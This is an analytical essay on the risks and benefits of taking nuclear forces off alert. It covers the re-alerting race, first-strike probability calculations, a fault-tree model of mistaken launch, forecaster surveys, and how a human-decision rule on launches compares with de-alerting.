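Kristensen and McKinzie call the re-alerting race a "straw man", partly because today's forces would also mobilise in a crisis. The United States would send more submarines to sea, load and disperse its bombers, and perhaps add spare warheads to its missiles. Russia would send its mobile missiles into the forests. Each country could see much of the other's mobilisation and might take it for preparation to strike. They argue that if such a race is destabilising for de-alerted forces, it is "just as destabilizing" for forces on alert.

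That goes too far, because by their own count the United States had 921 warheads on alert in 2012 and Russia had 893, so neither could have disarmed the other just by mobilising faster. Two countries that start with nothing on alert have more to fear from a rival's head start. In February 2022 Vladimir Putin publicly ordered Russia's nuclear forces into a "special regime of combat duty", and the United States did not raise its own alert level. Having hundreds of missiles already prepared presumably made it easier to stay calm.

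Their stronger argument is that the winner of a race still could not count on disarming the loser. They calculated the results of an attack with two nuclear warheads on each silo when every American and Russian weapon was off alert. On average, 88 American warheads in silos would survive a Russian attack, and 37 Russian ones would survive an American attack. They estimated that a Russian silo was a quarter as likely to survive as an American one. Using a Pentagon computer program, they found that 37 Russian warheads exploding over American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties. Submarines at sea would add to the retaliation.

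Kristensen and McKinzie also worked through a much smaller and more dangerous case. Two countries each have only ten missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile, and both are rushing to return their missiles to alert. One finishes first and fires 20 warheads, two at each enemy silo, which gives it a 95% chance of destroying any particular missile. Its chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one missile survives and destroys up to ten of the attacker's cities. They consider that risk unacceptable for any attacker.

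The answer changes quickly if the attack is more effective.

| Chance of destroying each missile | Chance of destroying all ten | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 65% |
| 95% | 60% | 40% |
| 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 1% |

With the same weapons, the attacker could raise its chance of destroying each silo from 95% to almost 99% by firing a third warhead at it. If a silo has a 5% chance of surviving two warheads, it has about a 22% chance of surviving one and about a 1% chance of surviving three. The attacker in the example has 80 warheads left, so it could fire a third at each of the ten silos and still have 70. It would then have an 89% chance of destroying all ten missiles. In practice, dust and debris from the first explosions might destroy some of the later warheads, so the third would probably add less than this.

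The multiplication also assumes that each missile's survival is independent of the others'. If the whole 5% chance of failure came instead from one mistake in the attacker's guidance software, the attack would destroy all ten missiles 95% of the time and none of them 5% of the time. The chance of any retaliation would fall from 40% to 5%, but the retaliation could involve all 100 warheads. Nobody has ever tried such an attack, so an attacker would also have to guess these probabilities, which supports Kristensen and McKinzie.

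Real forces are also much larger than ten missiles. Even with a 99% chance of destroying each of the 400 Minuteman missiles, an attacker would have only about a 2% chance of destroying them all, and four would survive on average. The ten-missile example is more relevant to a country that puts most of its warheads on a few missiles or in a few depots.

### What a frightened leader compares

A 40% chance of losing ten cities is a terrible risk compared with peace. But a leader in the middle of a race may not expect peace, and may be comparing the risk of attacking with the risk of being attacked. If the leader thinks that being struck first would be as bad as suffering retaliation, striking first looks safer when:

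chance that the rival will strike > chance that one of its missiles survives

In the ten-missile example, if a first strike had a 95% chance of destroying each missile, the leader would have to put the chance of a rival strike above 40% before striking first looked safer. If the chance of destroying each missile were 99%, the threshold would fall to 10%, which a leader could plausibly reach during a bad crisis. For the 400 Minuteman missiles, the threshold at the same 99% is about 98%, so a leader would have to be almost certain of a rival attack. These figures leave out the leader's reluctance to kill millions of people, which should raise the threshold.

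Kristensen and McKinzie also rely on the threat to cities. A country left with ten warheads could do little damage to the attacker's remaining forces, so it would have to threaten the attacker's people. But the attacker in their example still has 80 warheads and could destroy the victim's cities in return, so the victim's leader might decide not to retaliate. The United States has also said since 2013 that it does not intentionally target civilians, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that depends on targeting them.

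An attacker could not count on that restraint, though, and would risk losing ten of its cities. In a calm period, that risk is probably enough to prevent an attack. It is less likely to be enough when a leader already believes that those cities are about to be destroyed.

Part of the disagreement is about what nuclear weapons are for. Kristensen and McKinzie observe that supporters of de-alerting argue from deterrence, which requires only that some weapons survive to retaliate. Opponents also consider how to fight a nuclear war if deterrence fails, and want to destroy the enemy's weapons before it can fire them. A few dozen surviving warheads could be enough for deterrence but would be almost useless for destroying the enemy's weapons.

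The proposed first step, which covers only some of the silo missiles, would avoid most of the risk of such a race. In 2012 it would have left 660 American and 700 Russian warheads on alert, so neither side would have gained much by racing to restore the rest. But a leader who believed a false warning could still have launched the warheads that remained on alert.

### What has changed since 2012

Kristensen and McKinzie included two countries in their calculations, and expected Russia to follow an American lead partly because China was not thought to keep nuclear forces on alert. China's new silo fields and growing stockpile make Karas's criterion of equal re-alerting times much harder to meet, because each country would have to worry about two rivals re-alerting together.

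China alone could not destroy the 400 American silos, because firing two warheads at each would take 800 and its whole stockpile is about 620. China's missiles are more exposed, because the United States has far more warheads. Kristensen and McKinzie report that China, which kept its weapons off alert, developed mobile ICBMs after its leaders began to fear that American submarine missiles could destroy its silos. That history supports Karas's concern about survival, since a country that keeps its weapons off alert while its rivals do not may eventually decide that it needs weapons that are safer from attack or faster to launch.

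The end of New START in February 2026 removed the treaty's limit on deployed warheads and its inspections. In 2012 Kristensen and McKinzie thought it highly unlikely that a state could secretly re-alert enough weapons for a disarming strike. But according to the Sandia study of silo inspections, even ten surprise visits a year would probably have missed a secret reloading. Without inspections, a government would have to rely on satellites and spies, and could take longer to notice that a rival had started re-alerting. New agreements could restore inspections or add door sensors, but both countries would have to accept them.

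Conventional weapons are also a growing threat to de-alerted forces. Kristensen and McKinzie's figures cover only nuclear strikes on silos, whereas Karas wanted de-alerted forces to survive conventional attack as well. A missile in a closed silo is still hard to destroy with a conventional weapon, but the people and equipment needed to re-alert it are easier targets, because crews have to drive along open roads and warheads may have to leave a depot through a few gates. An attacker with accurate conventional missiles might keep a force off alert without using a nuclear weapon or destroying any silos.

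In June 2025 Ukraine damaged and destroyed Russian strategic bombers at their bases with small drones launched from trucks nearby. The attack showed that a country can lose part of its nuclear force to cheap conventional weapons far from the front line, though it is weak evidence about silos because the bombers were parked in the open. The risk is greatest for de-alerting measures that gather weapons in a few places or require a lot of outdoor work to reverse.

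If today's Minuteman missiles survived a nuclear attack at the rate that Kristensen and McKinzie estimated in 2012, roughly 70 to 80 would be left. The submarines at sea would add several hundred warheads. The newer threats therefore do not make the United States easy to disarm, but they make the details of a de-alerting plan more important, especially for countries with fewer or less secure submarines.

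### De-alerting that nobody can see

Podvig would avoid Warner's dilemma by giving up verification. Under his proposal, Russia and the United States would each lower the readiness of some of their forces in ways the other could not observe. A rival that could not tell which missiles were off alert would have to assume that all were ready, as it does today. It would therefore see no weakness to exploit, and it could not watch crews returning missiles to alert and conclude that an attack was coming.

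If American crews secretly switched off half of the 400 Minuteman missiles, an attacker would still have to aim at all 400, and the president could not launch the disabled half on a false warning.

Hidden de-alerting gives up the reassurance that visible de-alerting might offer to a Russian officer judging a warning and to governments deciding whether to de-alert too. Protection against a country's own mistakes would have to be reason enough to do it.

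Secrecy is also hard to maintain. A country could fairly easily hide changed war plans and submarines at lower readiness, but resetting hundreds of safety switches would require dozens of teams to visit the silos within a day or so, and a rival might notice the traffic. A spy could also reveal which missiles were disabled. The rival could then plan an attack around a weakness that the owner believed was secret.

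A country's leaders would still know that some of their own missiles were off alert, and might hurry to restore them in a crisis. The other side would be unaware of this, so it would be less dangerous than two governments reacting to each other. The leaders would also be less tempted to rush if their submarines could retaliate anyway.

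## Estimates of the risk and of what each measure removes

Whether de-alerting is worth the danger of a race depends partly on how likely a mistaken launch is today. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents what seems to be the most detailed public model of that risk. It estimates how often the United States or Russia might wrongly conclude that the other is attacking and fire in response, but excludes unauthorised launches, purely mechanical accidents and every other nuclear-armed state.

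### How the model works

The model is a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to estimate how often a nuclear power plant might fail. The disaster is at the top, and the events that could lead to it branch out below. The analyst adds the rates of events when any one of them would be enough, and multiplies the rate of the first by the chances of the others when all of them must happen.

In a calm period, a mistaken launch requires three steps. A false alarm has to be serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers have to promote it to a missile attack conference, which brings in the president, and the president has to launch. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia has equivalent steps. In a crisis, a minor alarm could also lead to a launch, because they assume that officers would treat it as serious if they could not explain it before time ran out. The model also includes a terrorist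 nuclear explosion that looks like the start of a missile attack, but this adds little to the total risk.

The model treats false alarms as a Poisson process, which means that they occur at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate:

chance of at least one alarm = 1 − e^(−rate × time)

If serious alarms average two a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is 86%. If each has a 1% chance of reaching the president, an average of 0.02 a year will do so, and the chance of at least one doing so in a given year is just under 2%. These figures assume that alarms occur independently, but a single fault can cause more than one. A faulty chip caused an alarm on 3 June 1980 and another three days later.

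A second formula gives the chance that officers are still puzzling over a minor alarm when the time for a decision runs out:

chance of an unresolved alarm = e^(−decision time ÷ average time to resolve an alarm)

Barrett and colleagues think the average time to resolve an alarm is most likely 3.5 minutes. With no decision time, every alarm is still unresolved at the deadline. The chance that an alarm is unresolved falls to 14% with Blair's seven minutes and to 0.3% with 20 minutes, so the extra 13 minutes make this about 40 times less likely. The exact figures depend on the assumed distribution of resolution times, which Barrett and colleagues chose for mathematical reasons and say somebody should check against data.

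### What goes into it

| Input | Values | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Minor alarms in each country | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Serious alarms in each country | None or two a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Average time to resolve a minor alarm | 1 to 6 minutes | Models from the 1980s |
| Decision time in a crisis, ICBM alarm | Most likely 20 minutes (US) or 16 (Russia) | A model from 1986 |
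| Decision time in a crisis, SLBM alarm | Most likely 3 minutes (US) or none (Russia) | A model from 1986 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that a serious alarm reaches a leader | Lower the more alarms officers have dismissed | A statistical rule |
| Chance that the leader launches, calm period | 0 to 100%, average 33% | One incident |
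| Chance that the leader launches, crisis | 0 to 100%, average 50% | No incidents |

Only the alarm counts come from systematic records, and those are more than 40 years old and entirely American. The last two rows strongly affect the result but are based on almost no evidence. The 50% average comes from treating every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. It does not mean that anyone expects leaders to launch half the time.

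The model's one incident from a calm period is the Norwegian rocket alarm of January 1995. Barrett and colleagues assume that Yeltsin considered a launch and declined, but Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used his nuclear briefcase during the alarm. If Podvig is right, the model has no incidents for calm periods either, and the average chance of a launch rises from 33% to 50%, which raises the estimated risk.

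A rough calculation with average inputs shows how the pieces fit together for calm periods. The two countries have about 1.7 serious alarms a year between them, or 63 over the 37 years that the model covers. If officers dismissed all 63, the statistical rule gives the next one a chance of 1 in 65 of reaching a leader, who launches one time in three:

1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3 = about 0.9% a year

Doubling the number of alarms hardly changes the 0.9% estimate, because about 127 alarms would then have been dismissed and each new one would have a chance of only 1 in 129. The estimate mostly reflects the 37 years without a known case and contains little information about warning systems. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem in the full model, where reducing false alarms lowers the risk by less than one would expect.

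They also seem to use the 1995 rocket inconsistently. They count it as a warning that reached a leader when they estimate how leaders behave, but apparently not when they estimate how often warnings reach leaders. Including it in the second estimate would double the 1 in 65.

### The yearly probability

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from these ranges. In their main version, a leader might launch on a false warning at any time. In the other version, leaders would believe such a warning only during a crisis.

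| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | Possible at any time | Possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are very wide. A risk of 0.02% a year adds up to a 1% chance of war over 50 years, while 7% a year adds up to 97%. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to put more weight on ranges and trends than on particular numbers. They think the flat ranges probably make some inputs too high, and that the total could be too low because the model leaves out many ways of failing.

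History does little to narrow this down. They calculate that 37 years without such a war is grounds for rejecting only an average estimate above 8% a year, and the calculation ignores survivorship bias, since a war might have left no one to make it. They also compare their result with an estimate of about 1% a year by Martin Hellman of Stanford University. The agreement gives their result less support than it appears to, because Hellman was estimating the risk of nuclear war between the two countries from all causes, and their model uses his figures for how often crises occur.

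The estimates could be badly wrong about Russia. Podvig argues that Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating. If Russian leaders would still wait, most of the Russian risk disappears, whatever their radars show.

The model's most useful result may be that about half of the mean risk in its main version comes from crises, even though, with average inputs, the United States and Russia spend only about 14 hours a year in them. An hour of crisis is therefore hundreds of times as dangerous as an hour of calm. But the 14-hour figure depends on treating the Cuban missile crisis as typical. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the nuclear threats that followed don't fit a model in which crises last at most 30 days, and it is unclear whether to count them as one crisis, several or none.

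### Moving submarines and lowering the alert

Barrett and colleagues tested two measures that they thought less likely than most forms of de-alerting to tempt anyone into a first strike. In one, missile submarines stay far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as ICBMs. In the other, which Podvig proposed, a country secretly takes its forces off alert part of the time.

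| Median yearly risk | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country is off alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries are off alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Moving the submarines helps only if the other country's leader, who gains the extra time, believes that they have really moved.

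These medians probably overstate how much the measure reduces risk. Barrett and colleagues describe the extra time as mattering only for unresolved minor alarms, which are dangerous only in a crisis. Calm periods contribute about half of the mean risk, so moving the submarines should cut the mean by at most half, whereas the median falls by two-thirds. The difference probably arises because many of the 10,000 runs include no serious alarms in calm periods, so almost all the risk in those runs comes from crises.

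Barrett and colleagues find that halving the time on alert roughly halves the risk, because they assume that a country off alert cannot launch on a false warning and that its time off alert is unrelated to crises. Governments, however, would be more likely to take their forces off alert when relations are good. If both countries were off alert in every calm period and on alert in every crisis, only the risk during crises would remain, and the mean risk would fall from 2% to 1%.

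The model leaves out several things that matter for choosing a policy. The chance of a crisis is a fixed input, so neither measure can make a crisis more or less likely in the model. No state in the model re-alerts its forces in response to a rival. The model also does not separately represent software that sorts the warning data, or an officer who approves whatever the software reports.

### Later estimates

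Researchers have since published broader models but have been reluctant to put numbers in them. Barrett's later paper for RAND contains fault trees for false alarms, the escalation of a conventional war and Perimeter, all without probabilities. Baum, De Neufville and Barrett (2018) also gave no estimate in *A model for the probability of nuclear war*, because they thought it would take more analysis than one paper could hold. Congress then ordered a study of how to analyse the risk of nuclear war. The study's first report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), examined methods but did not estimate the risk.

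In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting world events. They asked how likely an inadvertent attack was anywhere in the world before 2030, using Barrett and colleagues' definition of such an attack.

| Nuclear detonation by 2030, excluding tests | Experts, median | Middle half of experts | Superforecasters, median | Middle half of superforecasters |
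|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent (a response to a false warning) | 1.3% | 0.1–10% | 0.1% | 0.01–0.5% |
| Deliberate | 1.0% | 0.1–10% | 0.5% | 0.1–2% |
| Accidental (safeguards fail) | 1.0% | 0.01–10% | 0.05% | 0.01–0.3% |

Spread over five or six years, the inadvertent risk comes to about 0.2% a year for the experts and 0.02% for the superforecasters. Both are well below the model's median of 0.9%, although the survey covers every nuclear-armed state and the model covers only two. The superforecasters' figure is at the bottom of the model's 90% range.

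*Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a forecasting project from 2022, put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35%. Its forecasters thought nuclear escalation was most likely to start with an accident or a false alarm. Older expert surveys collected by Williams and colleagues imply annual risks from 0.05% to 2.2%, but they covered events as different as a single nuclear attack and the death of a tenth of humanity.

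The superforecasters' estimates deserve some extra weight because of their record, but that record comes from questions that resolve within a few years and often enough to score, and nobody has a record of predicting nuclear wars. A yearly risk between a few hundredths of a per cent and 1% seems a fair reading of the evidence, with no strong reason to prefer either end.

Williams and colleagues also asked experts and superforecasters how much six policies would reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than 10 million people, by 2045. The median expert expected a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states to cut the risk by 25%, and fail-safe reviews in all of those states to cut it by 20%. Superforecasters estimated 15% for the network and 10% for the reviews. Experts put the reduction from ending the American president's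 sole authority to launch at 10%, but 8% of them thought this would raise the risk, partly by slowing the American response in a crisis. Neither de-alerting nor a human-decision rule was among the six policies.

### What a human-decision rule removes

A simpler formula is enough to compare a human-decision rule with de-alerting:

yearly risk = serious false warnings × chance each is believed × chance of launch if believed

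Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has one serious false warning every two years, its leader believes 2% of them, and the leader launches in 30% of those cases. The risk of a mistaken launch is 0.5 × 2% × 30%, or 0.3% a year. An automated system that classified the same 2% as real would launch every time, making the risk 1% a year, so human authorisation prevents seven out of ten mistaken launches in this example.

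It does not follow that a promise to keep the person prevents them. If a person already decides, the risk is 0.3% before the promise and 0.3% after it. The rule preserves a check that exists and adds none. Its value lies in stopping a government from automating the decision later:

benefit of the rule = chance of automation without the rule × chance that the rule prevents it × extra risk from automation

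If there is a 5% chance that the government would otherwise automate the decision, and the rule would prevent that half the time, the benefit is 5% × 50% × 0.7 percentage points, or about 0.02 points a year. With a 50% chance of automation, the benefit would be ten times as large.

Estimates of the chance of automation rest on judgement. Schwartz and Horowitz expect few leaders to hand over a launch decision, which suggests that the chance is low. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked experienced forecasters the related question of how likely the United States and China were to make a neural network an essential part of their nuclear command systems by 2028. The median answers were 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

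Those figures cover tasks such as cleaning up signals, planning trajectories and choosing targets, not the authority to launch, and they count only cases that become public by 2038. One forecaster thought China more likely than the United States to adopt the technology (70% against 60%) but much less likely to be found out (15% against 35%). It could therefore be hard to check whether a country is following a written rule.

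The extra risk from automation is just as uncertain. In survey experiments with hypothetical Russian threats, members of the public thought an automated system more likely to launch by mistake, but *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) leaves open whether that is true after accounting for human error. In the example, an automated system would be safer than the leader if it classified fewer than 0.6% of false warnings as real, instead of 2%. No one can properly test whether a system meets that threshold without a realistic set of false warnings, and the system would also have to recognise a real attack.

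In Barrett's fault tree for Perimeter, a mistaken launch requires an activated system, signs of a nuclear explosion near Moscow, lost communications and an operator who lets the launch proceed. Removing the operator raises the probability of the last condition to 100% and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. One of the few numbers available for this tree is that about one asteroid a year explodes somewhere on Earth with the energy of at least 20 kilotons, more than the Hiroshima bomb. Very few would explode near Moscow, and fewer still while communications were down.

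A rule could do more if it changed how officers handle a warning, for example by requiring them to check the raw data independently. If this halved the share of false warnings that a leader believes, the risk in the example would fall from 0.3% to 0.15%, even in a country that had never considered automation. Most existing promises don't require such checks. If approval becomes a formality, the chance of launch can rise towards 100% without the government breaking its promise.

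### What de-alerting removes

De-alerting reduces the last part of the formula. While every weapon is off alert, a leader who believes a false warning cannot launch before the expected time of impact has passed without an attack, so the chance of a mistaken launch is close to zero.

The difficulty is that weapons may not stay off alert. A false warning is most dangerous in a crisis, when, as Karas warned, governments may already have re-alerted their forces. De-alerting is then most reliable when there is least danger. If both countries de-alert all their forces:

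share of risk removed = 1 − (share of risk that falls in crises × share of crises in which forces are re-alerted)

Suppose 80% of the risk falls in crises and governments re-alert in half of them. De-alerting would then remove the 20% of the risk that falls in calm periods and half of the 80% that falls in crises, for a total of 60%.

| Share of risk in crises | Re-alerted in 20% of crises | Re-alerted in 50% | Re-alerted in all |
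|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% removed | 75% removed | 50% removed |
| 80% | 84% removed | 60% removed | 20% removed |
| 100% | 80% removed | 50% removed | Nothing removed |

The top and bottom rows match the two versions of Barrett and colleagues' model. The result that half the risk falls in crises follows largely from assuming that a leader might believe a false warning in a calm period, not from data. The bottom row is more suitable for readers who find that assumption implausible.

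No country has put its whole force off alert and then faced a crisis, so the share of crises in which a country would re-alert is also a guess. Past changes in alert level give some indirect evidence. Barrett and colleagues report that the United States raised its alert level in 1962, in 1973 and on 11 September 2001, and that the Soviet Union did so in 1962, in 1968 and in the early 1980s. The United States did not raise its level in February 2022, but it already had hundreds of missiles ready. On this record, the assumption that countries would re-alert in only half of all crises looks optimistic.

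Governments would also be most likely to re-alert in the worst crises. If they re-alerted in only half of crises, but that half carried 80% of the crisis risk, de-alerting would remove 36% of the total risk instead of 60%.

A half-hour launch delay is enough to outlast a single false alarm, but a crisis of 13 to 30 days could outlast much longer delays. Crews could undo a 24-hour delay on the first day, and the forces would then be on alert for nearly all of the dangerous period. If the warheads were in depots and took months to reload, many would still be off their missiles when the crisis ended. The measures that take longest to reverse therefore protect best against false warnings in a crisis, but they also give a frightened government the most reason to start reversing them early.

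With the invented numbers used so far, de-alerting removes 60% of a 0.3% annual risk, or 0.18 percentage points. That is about ten times the reduction from the human-decision rule if the chance of automation is 5%, and about the same if the chance is 50%. The comparison favours de-alerting because it assumes that both countries take part and include their submarines. If only one country de-alerts and the two carry equal risk, de-alerting removes 30% of their combined risk.

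### Subtracting the risk of deliberate war

So far the arithmetic counts only mistakes. A measure that prevents a launch on a false warning but makes a deliberate attack more tempting could leave the world worse off:

net benefit = mistaken-launch risk removed − deliberate-war risk added

Barrett and colleagues give examples of how each of the two measures they tested could make a deliberate attack easier. If a country moved its submarines away and its rival stopped expecting an attack from nearby, the country could send them back for a surprise attack. If one country learned to detect when the other's forces were off alert, it would know when to strike. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Baum calls for further analysis of the effects on other risks, including intentional nuclear war, before either measure is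 recommended.

The increase in deliberate risk that would cancel the benefit of de-alerting depends on whose estimates one uses. The superforecasters put the chance of an inadvertent detonation by 2030 at 0.1% and of a deliberate one at 0.5%. If de-alerting removed 60% of the inadvertent risk, that would be a reduction of 0.06 percentage points, which a one-eighth increase in the deliberate risk would cancel. The experts' median estimates were 1.3% and 1.0%, so the reduction would be 0.78 points, and the deliberate risk would have to rise by more than three-quarters to cancel it.

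The forecasters thought a deliberate detonation would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe more than an inadvertent one would. When told that an inadvertent detonation would happen by 2030, the median expert and the median superforecaster each tripled their estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by 2045. For a deliberate detonation, the median expert multiplied the estimate by four and the median superforecaster by 6.7. A small increase in deliberate risk therefore matters more than the subtraction suggests, because the subtraction treats the two kinds of detonation as equally bad.

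Nobody has measured how much de-alerting would raise the risk of a deliberate attack. The race to re-alert is a reason to expect some increase, though probably a small one, because hundreds of warheads at sea would survive an attack. De-alerting might also lower this risk, if a day's delay gave a leader who had decided to attack time to reconsider. A one-eighth rise is small enough that critics of de-alerting could be right about the total risk even if they are wrong that a race is likely.
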